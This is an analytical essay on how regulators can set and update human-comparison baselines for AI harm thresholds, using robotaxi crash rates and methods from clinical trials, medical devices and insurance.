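Waymo's figure for the human crash rate in San Francisco is five times the IIHS figure. For the IIHS figure, Teoh and colleagues used a wider urban area, did not reweight it towards the streets where Waymo drives and added nothing for unreported crashes. A rule requiring robotaxis to be 20% safer than people would set a threshold of 5.4 from Waymo's figure and 1.0 from the IIHS figure. Either threshold could work if the regulator counted robotaxi crashes the same way as human ones. But a company that could take the human rate from one source and its own rate from the other could pass almost any test, so the rule has to specify how to count both.

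### Choosing the drivers

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver of a passenger vehicle in the areas it serves, and Teoh and colleagues do much the same. Some critics want a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that it measures the effect on the status quo, and that nobody records how many miles sober or attentive people drive. It has tested its software against a model of an attentive driver, but can't turn that model into a crash rate. It also knows of no public data for a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

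Mileage is nearly always the missing figure. A city that expects to need a separate crash rate for sober drivers, professional drivers or people without driver-assistance software should begin surveying their mileage now, because no later analysis of crash reports can recover it. No national rule requires robotaxi companies to publish their mileage. Waymo does, but Teoh and colleagues had to leave other companies out of their comparison of crash rates because they lacked mileage data for them. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, location and mode of operation.

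### Objections to Waymo's results

Empty cars probably explain some of Waymo's advantage. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car, which has no occupant to injure. Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes with an airbag deployment were 82% lower as well. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

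Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could cancel part of the benefit by putting more traffic on the road. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. That calculation doesn't cover passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus.

Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Matching the human benchmark to those areas makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. The hub's comparison still leaves out freeways.

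Waymo's employees also wrote the main benchmark papers. The IIHS result is reassuring because outside researchers using a different method also found a large reduction. Its findings for individual cities are less reassuring. Across all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

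### Whether the human figures are up to date

Waymo updates its own mileage every few months but has updated its human benchmark more slowly. The release notes link to data files published from September 2024 to September 2025, and every file that covers the comparison has "2022benchmark" in its name. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* calculated new rates from 2023 data, but Waymo still describes the human figures in its results through June 2026 as those of the earlier benchmark papers, adjusted for location. Waymo (2026) said in June that it was comparing its cars with human drivers "in the same areas over the same period". If the human rates still come from 2022, they cover the same areas but a different period.

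The IIHS study took its human data from the same years as its robotaxi data, which matters because human crash rates change. Between 2022 and 2024, the human injury-crash rate rose from 1.21 to 1.61 per million miles in Phoenix and fell from 1.39 to 1.09 in San Francisco. Changes in reporting may explain part of this. Even so, a threshold fixed to 2022 would have been about a quarter too strict for Phoenix by 2024 and over a quarter too loose for San Francisco. Neither error would overturn an 82% reduction, but either could determine whether a system close to the threshold passes.

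### What to archive

A single published rate is of little use ten years later, because nobody can adjust it for a new mix of streets or correct a mistake in it. Waymo's archive is a good model because it includes mileage by location, a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, and human crash counts and mileage for each small cell of the map. Old versions remain available, and the release notes record each change of method. When Waymo found in January 2025 that an earlier file had wrongly marked eight crashes as causing no injury, outsiders could see which crashes had changed.

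Archivists should save details that seem unnecessary at the time, since the source may stop collecting them. The federal form dropped crash addresses and zip codes in June 2025, and zip codes did not return until that September.

The archive also needs a range for the human rate that accounts for uncertainty about unreported crashes as well as chance. Suppose that police in the example city record 2.72 injury crashes per million miles. If 32% go unreported, the true rate is 4.0 and the threshold is 3.2. If the unreported share is 20%, the threshold should be 2.7, and if it is 40%, the threshold should be 3.6. Counting more crashes won't narrow that range. A survey of drivers or a comparison with hospital records could, if the city does it while there are still enough human drivers to study.

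### Human baselines for AI models

Developers of general AI models have no equivalent of police crash reports, so they have to recruit and test people before they can say that a model is better than people at answering questions about images or planning a laboratory experiment. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 such baselines and found many of them too weak or too poorly described to support a comparison. It recommends much the same steps as a crash benchmark requires. Evaluators should decide which population the baseline represents, recruit enough people from it, give people and models the same questions and scoring, check the quality of the human work, and publish the uncertainty and the data.

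Many developers still don't report a human baseline or explain how they measured it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those gave a score without saying how many people took part. One report stated a time limit for participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can now tell from the reports.

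They then measured how much such details matter. In the main experiments, people answered 960 questions under four conditions. Online participants averaged 66.9% accuracy when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. On one of the ten benchmarks, the gap between conditions reached 24 percentage points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who saw the image briefly and 6 beat those who had unlimited time. If a model had to be "at least as accurate as a person", more than twice as many models would therefore pass when the human baseline came from brief viewing as when it came from unlimited viewing.

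The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), asks developers who test models for chemical and biological risks to describe who the human participants were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one was not feasible or appropriate and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can comply with it and still have a poor baseline.

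### Leaving some of the work to people

An archive only records what people could do in the past, so a regulator also needs a retained human arm, which is a share of the work left to humans in order to measure how well they perform now. The most reliable way to create one is to assign cases at random, so that neither the workers nor the AI company can choose the easy ones.

The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. From April 2021 to December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the arm without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard method in much of Europe. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each of the highest-risk mammograms, and one read each of the rest.

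Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the human arm, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if it was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise the rate of false alarms among healthy women. In an earlier analysis, AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

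Because both arms of MASAI ran at the same sites in the same months, a change in patients or staffing would have affected both. The Polish colonoscopy study compared one period with another, so such a change could have skewed its results. But MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so its results don't show how safe the software would be alone. Its human arm also ended with the trial, and if Swedish clinics adopt AI everywhere, the baseline of 1.76 can no longer be updated.

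A small permanent human arm would make it hard to detect changes in human performance. If a screening programme left 2% of 100,000 women to unaided radiologists, it could expect three or four interval cancers among them, too few to detect anything but a collapse in performance. To detect smaller changes, the programme would have to combine data from many years or many clinics, or track a more frequent outcome such as the number of cancers found.

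In the example city, a booking app could send a human driver to a random 2% of customers. The city would have to count each trip in the group the app assigned it to, even if the customer cancelled and took a robotaxi, or it would repeat METR's problem with withheld tasks. This would measure hired drivers instead of the general public, so the city should compare the crash rates of both groups while both exist. If hired drivers cause 3.0 injury crashes per million miles when the public causes 4.0, a later rate of 2.7 among hired drivers would suggest about 3.6 for the public, as long as the ratio between the two rates has not changed.

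### Unaided tests and manual practice

A regulator can also test people without AI from time to time. In PERFORMS, a British breast screening scheme, staff read sets of difficult mammograms whose outcomes are known. No patient is at risk, everyone reads the same cases, and the organisers can include far more cancers than a reader would see in an ordinary week. Repeating some cases over the years would show whether unaided readers were getting worse.

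People may behave differently in such tests than in practice. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than when reading the same kind of mammograms in an experiment. The viewing conditions in *HumanVQA* had a similar influence. Test results are therefore better for tracking change than for setting the level of a threshold.

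Aviation has the longest experience of keeping people in practice at work that machines normally do. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The alert was advisory, but American rules now require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

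Practice has to cover the skills that people are losing. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Practising only hand control would not have covered those weaker skills.

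Practice also produces no baseline unless somebody records the results. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. A city that required its robotaxi supervisors to drive for a few hours each month would have the same problem if it didn't log their miles or mistakes.

### The cost of measuring people

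Keeping a human arm for comparison gives some people a worse service once the AI system is safer. Suppose that robotaxis in the example city cause 1.0 injury crash per million miles and human drivers still cause 4.0. Each million miles driven by people then results in about three extra injury crashes. The city needs to record about 96 human crashes to measure the human rate to within 20% either way. That takes 24 million miles of human driving, which would cause 72 more injury crashes than robotaxis would over the same distance.

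Medical researchers usually justify random allocation by equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Equipoise could justify the MASAI trial in 2021, but it would be harder to claim now for a new trial that withheld the same software, and the robotaxi results raise the same difficulty. Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but makes the groups unrepresentative again. When an AI service can't yet reach everyone, a regulator can choose at random who gets it first, and those who wait are no worse off than they would have been anyway. This is no longer possible once the service is available to everyone.

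A small human arm may be enough when the AI system is far ahead. Under the 20% rule, a fleet with a rate of 1.0 crashes per million miles passes if the human rate is above 1.25. If human drivers had 16 crashes in 4 million miles, their rate would be between about 2.3 and 6.5, so the fleet would pass. That would be 12 more crashes than expected if the fleet had driven those miles. Waymo made a similar calculation with 71 million robotaxi miles and found that its lower rate of airbag crashes would have been statistically significant against only 10 million human miles.

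The city needs more human driving data when a fleet is near its limit. If robotaxis had 3.0 crashes per million miles, the city would have to show that the human rate was above 3.75. To distinguish a human rate of 4.0 from 3.75, it would need nearly 1,000 human crashes over about 250 million miles, which is more than two years of all the driving in the city. Rare harms take even more miles to measure. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, it would take 9.6 billion miles to observe 96 of them. No city could justify keeping that much human driving just to measure it.

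Testing people in simulators or on old cases avoids the injuries, but the results are evidence about real harm only if somebody has checked them against real harm. The example city could do this by testing several hundred drivers in a simulator and tracking their crashes on the road for some years afterwards, but it would have to start while those drivers were still driving.

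## Estimating the missing comparison with methods from clinical trials

Once robotaxis do nearly all the driving in the example city, nobody can measure how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they can't use a placebo. They learn most about a drug by giving some patients an inactive treatment instead, but if an effective drug already exists, those patients may die or suffer permanent injury without it. The International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug trials, considers placebos generally inappropriate in such cases, so researchers have to infer how untreated patients would have fared.

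In the example city, human drivers correspond to the placebo. The old treatment is a robotaxi fleet that the city compared with human drivers while it still could, and the new treatment is a later fleet that arrived when hardly anyone still drove.

### Non-inferiority trials

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by more than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to choose the margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). A drug that passes would probably have beaten a placebo if the trial had included one, but it may not be as good as the old drug.

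The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The agency pooled the placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, and found that it had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. That estimate could be too high by chance, so the FDA used the lower end of its confidence interval, 2.1 points. This cautious estimate of the old drug's whole effect is M1. A new drug that lost all of it might be no better than a placebo, so the FDA also had to decide how much loss was acceptable. It chose half, which gave a margin, M2, of 1.05 points. Reteplase then had to meet this test in a trial against streptokinase:

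upper confidence limit of (new death rate − old death rate) < M2

The trial ruled out an increase of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved the drug.

M1 comes from data, while M2 is a judgement about how much benefit it is acceptable for patients to lose. M2 can never be larger than M1. Trials typically aim to keep at least half of the old treatment's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, though researchers may be tempted to set a wide margin because a narrow one requires a bigger trial. The FDA accepts a wider margin for a drug with another important advantage, such as fewer side effects, but somebody has to demonstrate that advantage. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, gives the example of dissolving scaffolds for blocked arteries. Their designers expected fewer late clots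 than with ordinary stents, but the expected advantages did not appear when researchers compared the two.

The example city could use the same steps. Suppose human drivers caused 4.0 injury crashes per million miles when the first robotaxis, Fleet A, caused 2.0. Fleet A's estimated benefit is 2.0 fewer crashes, and M1 is the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.6. The city requires every fleet to be 20% safer than human drivers, or at least 0.8 fewer crashes. A new fleet can therefore give up 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 of Fleet A's benefit, so M2 is 0.8. Years later, the city can test Fleet B without counting human crashes again. Fleet B passes if the city can show that Fleet B's crash rate is less than 0.8 above Fleet A's on the same streets in the same months. If the two fleets are equally safe, the city needs about 49 million miles from each for an 80% chance of showing that Fleet B passes. Halving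 the margin would quadruple the miles needed.

To copy this method, a regulator needs a sound comparison between Fleet A and human drivers, preferably several. The FDA warns that a single past study can't show how much an effect varies between studies, and suggests using a wider confidence interval when there is only one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that matching a treatment that lacks good evidence adds little. An AI system that entered service without a sound comparison with humans therefore can't serve as the reference, however long it has been running.

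Fleet A also has to stay on the road. A drug company can make the same drug for decades, but a robotaxi company replaces its software and eventually its cars. The regulator would have to require the company to keep carrying some passengers in the old cars with the old software.

A badly run non-inferiority trial is more likely to pass a bad product, because mistakes tend to hide real differences between treatments. In an ordinary trial, the same mistakes tend to make a new drug fail. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment and researchers still count them in their original groups, the chance of accepting a drug that should fail can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Two robotaxi fleets could also look more similar than they are if the same remote operators rescued both from difficult situations, or if the company recorded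 crashes poorly for both.

The arithmetic also applies to a harm threshold because deaths and crashes are both events that a regulator wants to limit. But the FDA's guidance covers whether a drug works and gives no recommendations for judging its safety, so a city that used the method for safety could not cite it as support. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, lists "non-inferiority of risk profiles" as a separate aim in a draft guideline.

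### The constancy assumption

A non-inferiority trial takes the old treatment's effect compared with placebo from past studies instead of measuring it. This relies on the constancy assumption, that the effect would be the same today. The confidence intervals don't cover the risk that this assumption is wrong, and the FDA calls that uncertainty "largely unquantifiable".

Changes in the other treatments patients receive can undermine the assumption. ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to standard treatment, and the FDA says it doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors would still have the same effect. Differences in patients, doses or outcome definitions can cause the same problem. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* uses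 the term "placebo creep" for cases where a treatment's advantage over placebo has fallen over time.

Some drugs' effects vary from trial to trial. Well-designed trials of effective drugs for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to show a benefit over placebo. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no effect, although the other trials all favoured aspirin. If a new drug performs as well as an old one in a trial without a placebo group, either both worked or neither did. A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a real difference, but without a placebo group, its own data can't confirm this. *Through the looking glass* reports that European regulators suggest adding a placebo group wherever that is ethical. For robotaxis, keeping a small group of human drivers for comparison would provide the same check.

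In the example city, the assumption would fail if human drivers' crash rate would have fallen. Suppose better brakes would have lowered it to 3.0 injury crashes per million miles by the time Fleet B arrived, while Fleet A's rate stayed at 2.0. Fleet A's real benefit would then be 1.0 instead of the 1.6 the city assumed. Given enough miles of data, Fleet B would pass with a rate of 2.7, although it would be only 10% safer than human drivers would have been.

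A regulator can reduce some of this risk by comparing ratios instead of differences. The FDA notes that relative effects may be more stable than absolute ones when the underlying rate of harm changes. Fleet A's crash rate was half the human rate, or at most 60% of it on the cautious estimate. To stay below 80% of the human rate, Fleet B's rate can be up to 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33 times Fleet A's. Suppose calmer streets halve every rate, so the human rate would be 2.0 and Fleet A's would be 1.0. The fixed margin of 0.8 would allow Fleet B a rate of 1.8, only 10% below the human rate. The ratio would limit it to 1.33, a third below the human rate. But the ratio doesn't solve the problem of better brakes, which changed only the human rate.

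If researchers know how a treatment's effect varies between types of patient, they can also correct for a different mix of patients, much as Chen and colleagues reweighted human crash rates to match Waymo's streets. Otherwise, the FDA treats any allowance for changed conditions as a matter of judgement. A city that kept records of the ages of its cars, the mix of streets and the use of driver-assistance software could at least tell which of these conditions had changed since its last human comparison.

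Sometimes researchers can avoid the assumption. When a new drug can work alongside an established one, the FDA suggests giving everyone the established drug and adding either the new drug or a placebo. A hospital could likewise have every scan read as usual, with its current AI, and add a new system for a random half. This would measure what the new system contributed without withholding the usual reading from any patient. This design can't help with robotaxis, because only one system can drive a car at a time.

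The analogy with clinical trials is weakest for the placebo. A sugar pill is the same in every trial, even if the patients and their other treatments change, but human drivers may lose skill, buy safer cars or start to rely on software. Before asking whether Fleet A's advantage over human drivers has stayed constant, the city has to decide whether to define it relative to people as they drove then or as they would drive now.

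### Biocreep

If each new treatment is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe biocreep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next one.

Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack within a year, and a drug reduces this to 6%. Each new drug may be up to 1.5 percentage points worse than the one before.

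| Treatment | Compared with | Patients who have a heart attack | Benefit over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.0% | |
| Original drug | No treatment | 6.0% | 4.0 points |
| First replacement | Original drug | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| Second replacement | First replacement | 9.0% | 1.0 point |
| Third replacement | Second replacement | 10.5% | −0.5 points |

The third replacement is worse than no treatment, although every drug passed its trial. A margin of 1.5 points was reasonable for the first replacement because it kept more than half of the original benefit. By the third, the margin was larger than the remaining benefit. The example city would have the same problem if it kept a margin of 0.8 and compared each robotaxi fleet only with the one before. The permitted rate would rise from 2.0 to 2.8, 3.6 and then 4.4 injury crashes per million miles, above the original human rate.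 AI companies that compare each release only with the previous one run a similar risk.

These examples assume the worst at every step. In a well-run trial, a drug that is truly 1.5 points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance of three such drugs passing in a row is about 1 in 64,000. But drugs with smaller losses are much more likely to pass, and those losses could add up over more generations. If patients switching treatments raised the chance of a wrong pass to 10%, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 1,000.

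Some margins in medicine are wide enough to cause concern. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that trials of heart stents and valves often allowed the new device more than 1.5 times the old one's event rate. If three successive devices were each allowed exactly 1.5 times the rate of the one before, the third could have 3.4 times the original rate. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 paper, describes biocreep as a real risk for newer drugs that prevent migraine, because several similar drugs with slightly different effects are on the market.

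The remedy is to compare every new treatment with the original. The third replacement would then have to stay below 7.5%, just like the first. The migraine paper recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. But some patients then have to take the original drug after better ones have become available, which may be unethical for the same reason as giving them a placebo. The original may also have gone out of production. The older the placebo-controlled trials are, the harder it is to defend the constancy assumption.

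A cheaper version compares each new drug with the current one but reduces the margin by whatever earlier replacements may have lost. If the total margin is 1.5 points and the first replacement could be 1.0 point worse than the original, the second may be at most 0.5 points worse than the first. A trial with a margin of 0.5 needs about nine times as many patients as one with a margin of 1.5, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

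Software makes part of the remedy easier because a company can store an exact copy of Fleet A's driving system. It could then run the old and new systems on the same recorded traffic without endangering anybody. The city would still need evidence that results on recordings predict crashes on the road. Carrying passengers with the old system would expose them to any faults that later versions had fixed.

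### HIV prevention trials without a placebo group

HIV prevention researchers have found a way to estimate the placebo result from current data. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid infection. The FDA approved the first PrEP drug, a daily pill called F/TDF, based on placebo-controlled trials, according to *Promising results of HIV prevention trials highlight the benefits of collaboration*. International guidelines now recommend it, so giving people at risk a placebo would be unethical. A non-inferiority trial against F/TDF would not have worked for women either. The pill's effect had varied too much in earlier trials, partly because many women did not take it regularly, and the constancy assumption did not hold.

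The drug company Gilead Sciences therefore used a different design for PURPOSE 1, its trial of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection. The researchers estimated how often infections occurred without PrEP by testing the people they screened for entry.

They screened 8,402 sexually active girls and women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda who were not using PrEP and had not taken an HIV test in the past three months. A laboratory tested 8,094 of them and found 504 HIV infections. Because antibodies to HIV change in the months after infection, the laboratory then examined the antibodies in the infected samples and classed 92 of the infections as recent.

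A simplified calculation shows how this gives an annual rate. If an infection looks recent for about half a year, then 92 recent infections among the 7,590 uninfected participants mean

92 ÷ (7,590 × 0.5 years) = 0.024

or 2.4 infections per 100 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. The trial's fuller calculation gave a background rate of 2.41.

The researchers then randomly assigned uninfected participants to lenacapavir, F/TDF or a newer daily pill called F/TAF. *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* gives the results.

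| Group | Participants | New infections | Infections per 100 person-years | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background estimate | 8,094 | | 2.41 | 1.82 to 3.19 |
| Lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.19 |
| F/TAF | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 | 1.44 to 2.76 |
| F/TDF | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 | 0.96 to 2.74 |

The evidence for lenacapavir is very strong. A true background rate of 1.0, less than half the estimate, would still have been five times the upper limit for lenacapavir. The drug also did better than F/TDF in the randomised comparison, which doesn't depend on the background estimate.

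Neither pill's infection rate was clearly below the estimated background rate. Blood samples showed that most participants in both groups took fewer than two pills a week, and those who took F/TAF more regularly were much less likely to become infected. Without that background estimate, a trial that compared only F/TAF with F/TDF would have found no clear difference, and anyone who assumed that F/TDF was working as well as in its most successful trials might have concluded that F/TAF worked too.

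A second trial, PURPOSE 2, used the same design, mainly with men who have sex with men. *Not Today* reports a background rate of 2.37, compared with 0.93 for F/TDF and 0.10 for lenacapavir. The F/TDF rate was 61% below the background rate in PURPOSE 2, but only 30% below it in PURPOSE 1. A regulator who had used F/TDF's effect in one group to predict its effect in the other would have been badly wrong.

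The design assumes that the people screened resemble those who joined the trial, and in PURPOSE 1 their characteristics were similar. It also assumes that the antibody test correctly identifies recent infections. Earlier studies suggest that the method may underestimate the true background rate, which would make a drug look less effective than it is. In *Estimation of the counterfactual HIV incidence in the PURPOSE trials* (2025), Kelley, Matovu Kiweewa and colleagues recalculated the background rates with different test settings and compared them with other estimates of the infection rate without PrEP.

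Participants' risk also has to stay about the same after they join the trial, which could have lowered it by giving them condoms and counselling. Other sexually transmitted infections remained common, at about 50 per 100 person-years in every group, so participants were probably still at considerable risk of HIV. European regulators accepted the evidence, and in July 2025 their scientific committee recommended authorising lenacapavir for prevention (*Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir*).

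The example city could do something similar by checking the recent driving records of people who sign up for robotaxis. Suppose that 20,000 new customers each drove 5,000 miles in the previous year, or 100 million miles together, and had 300 injury crashes. Their rate is 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, and the threshold for the robotaxis that replace their driving is 2.4. The 3.0 rate comes from people who are giving up driving, so it avoids the bias from measuring only those who continue. The city would need customers' permission, crash records from insurers and a reliable count of past miles.

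Some people may sign up because they have just had a crash, which would make the estimated human crash rate too high. PURPOSE 1 addressed a similar problem by excluding anyone with a recent HIV test, since they might have been less likely than others to have HIV. The city could exclude crashes and miles driven in the last few weeks before sign-up, or ask people why they joined. It couldn't use the method to estimate deaths, because drivers who died in crashes never become customers. Customers may also travel at different times or in different places once they no longer have to drive.

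The method works only while people are still switching from human driving. PURPOSE 1 could recruit thousands of people who were not using PrEP, but if robotaxis had already replaced nearly all human driving, new customers would have no recent driving to measure. The city could then look for places where robotaxis were just arriving, but it would have to adjust for differences in streets and drivers.

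### Fixed pass marks for heart valves

Medical device regulators sometimes evaluate a new device without a comparison group. They test whether it performs acceptably against objective performance criteria, which are complication rates from past devices. Artificial heart valves are the best-known example.

The criteria depended on decades of good records. According to *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023), the surgeon Albert Starr implanted the first successful heart valve in 1960 and followed his patients for life, starting with the first. By 2016 his database covered more than 40,000 patients. Other surgeons also published results, and a 1992 review combined 81 publications on 59,281 valves. It reported each complication as a rate per 100 years of valve use (a percentage a year).

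The FDA proposed randomised trials for new valves at a workshop in 1993. Manufacturers argued for using historical rates instead, and the FDA's 1994 guidance adopted average rates from published studies and earlier applications. A new valve's rate of each complication had to be significantly below twice the average. The researchers who first suggested doubling the average called the choice "arbitrary". For a complication with an average rate of 1.2% a year, the limit was 2.4%, and a manufacturer needed 800 valve-years of data. Over that period, a valve with the average rate would have about 10 complications, and one at the limit would have about 19.

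Grunkemeier reports that complications after surgery have forced only one approved valve off the market. The FDA had approved that valve without the test, as a modification of an older one, and a later analysis showed that it would have failed. This record is encouraging, but Grunkemeier helped to develop the criteria, and nobody knows how many bad valves randomised trials would have caught.

The pass marks soon became outdated. Grunkemeier and Anderson (1998) noted that the FDA planned to revise its guidance three to five years after first releasing it in December 1993. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the 1994 figures in 2005, and the FDA still recommended them in 2010, even though it asked for control data from studies published in the past five years. The revision began in 2012, and Wu, Butchart and colleagues (2014) published it in *Clinical evaluation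 of new heart valve prostheses*. It used studies from 1999 to 2012, covering 38,788 valves, and FDA reports on 13,195 more.

The revision lowered every rate, set separate figures for the heart's aortic and mitral valves and dropped two of the seven complications. It also relaxed the statistical test. The old rule required the upper confidence limit of a new valve's rate to be below twice the average, whereas now only the observed rate has to be. *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis* (Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues, 2017) gives the old pass marks, and *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* (Rösler, Lucchese and colleagues, 2023) gives the new ones. The last two columns of the table show how many complications each rule would allow in 800 valve-years.

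| Complication | Old pass mark (% a year) | New pass mark (% a year) | Most allowed, old rule | Most allowed, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots that travel to other organs | 5.0 | 3.0 | 29 | 23 |
| Infection of the heart lining | 2.4 | 1.0 | 11 | 7 |
| Major bleeding | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7 | 9 |
| Major leak around the valve | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Clot on the valve | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

*Pass marks for animal-tissue valves, with the new ones for the aortic position. The old-rule counts use exact one-sided 95% Poisson limits.*

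The lower pass marks made the test stricter for travelling clots and infections. For major bleeding, the pass mark fell by a third, but the rule now allows two more cases because the statistical test is weaker. A regulator who revises an AI harm threshold should therefore publish the statistical test with the threshold, and calculate how many incidents the old and new rules each allow a company.

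Very rare complications are hard to judge this way. Rösler and colleagues found one clot on an aortic valve, a rate of 0.22% a year, which was above the limit of 0.08%. They called it an isolated case and considered the valve safe. A valve with one clot can meet that limit only if it has more than 1,250 valve-years of data.

A device can also miss an old pass mark because the patients have changed. Klautz and colleagues tested a new valve in 686 people, in a trial funded by its manufacturer, Medtronic. The valve met the old pass marks for everything except bleeding. Major bleeding occurred at 2.7% a year, with an upper limit of 4.3%, against a pass mark of 1.8%. They suggested that the valve was not the cause, because two-thirds of the patients were already taking drugs that reduce clotting and 11 of the 15 bleeds happened in people on such drugs.

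Most of the bleeds also happened within six months of surgery, and only 270 patients had completed a year. The test assumes a constant risk over time, so it overestimated the long-term rate. These explanations are plausible, but without a control group nobody can tell how often similar patients would have bled with another valve.

To copy the approach, an AI regulator would need results from many comparable systems, with common definitions of harm and complete records of exposure. Suppose that robotaxi fleets on ordinary city streets average 1.0 injury crash per million miles. Doubling the average gives a pass mark of 2.0. Under the older statistical test, an average fleet would need roughly 10 million miles for a good chance of passing, far fewer than the 49 million that Fleets A and B would each need in the non-inferiority trial. The regulator would also need different figures for different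 kinds of street, as ISO separated the aortic and mitral positions.

The criteria compare new valves with old valves, which is enough because doctors already know that patients with severe valve disease do better with a replacement. An average for robotaxis doesn't show that they are safer than human drivers. The regulator has to establish that separately, while there are still human drivers to compare them with, or the pass mark could preserve a level of harm that was never acceptable.

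The approach also doesn't suit a new kind of system with no comparable predecessors. *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria* (2016) explains that the FDA traditionally required stricter evidence, including randomised trials, when manufacturers developed valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel. An average taken from robotaxis would be equally unsuitable for judging the first driverless trucks.

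A valve also stays the same once implanted, while a robotaxi's software may change several times during 10 million miles of testing, so the regulator has to decide which updates require a new test. The withdrawn valve had reached patients as a modification of an approved design, and AI companies could use the same route by describing a major change as an update.

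## Updating an old baseline with methods from insurance

The FDA was still recommending its 1994 heart-valve figures in 2010. An insurer that set prices from figures that old would soon lose money, or lose customers to a competitor with better figures. Insurers have to price next year's policies from past claims, even if there are few claims or conditions have since changed. Their actuaries adjust old data for changes in the people insured, project any trend forward and blend the result with recent data. Actuaries call the blending step credibility weighting. Several American insurance laws and regulations require it, according to the textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*.

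Suppose the example city measured its human baseline of 4.0 injury crashes per million miles five years ago. People now drive only 10 million miles a year there and have 65 injury crashes, a rate of 6.5. The old rate is precise but out of date, while the new one is noisy and comes mostly from risky drivers. The city wants to know what the rate would be if people still did all the driving.

### Standardising for a changed mix of people

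Standardisation removes the effect of a change in who is being measured. An actuary divides people into groups with different risks, calculates the rate for each group, and averages those rates using a fixed set of weights. Demographers do the same with age groups to compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population.

In the example city, cautious drivers once did 80% of the driving but now do 30% of the human driving that remains. They had 9 injury crashes in 3 million miles, and risky drivers had 56 in 7 million, so the two groups' rates are still 3 and 8 per million miles. Weighting those rates by the original shares gives the original overall rate of 4.0, so the rise to 6.5 comes entirely from the change in who drives.

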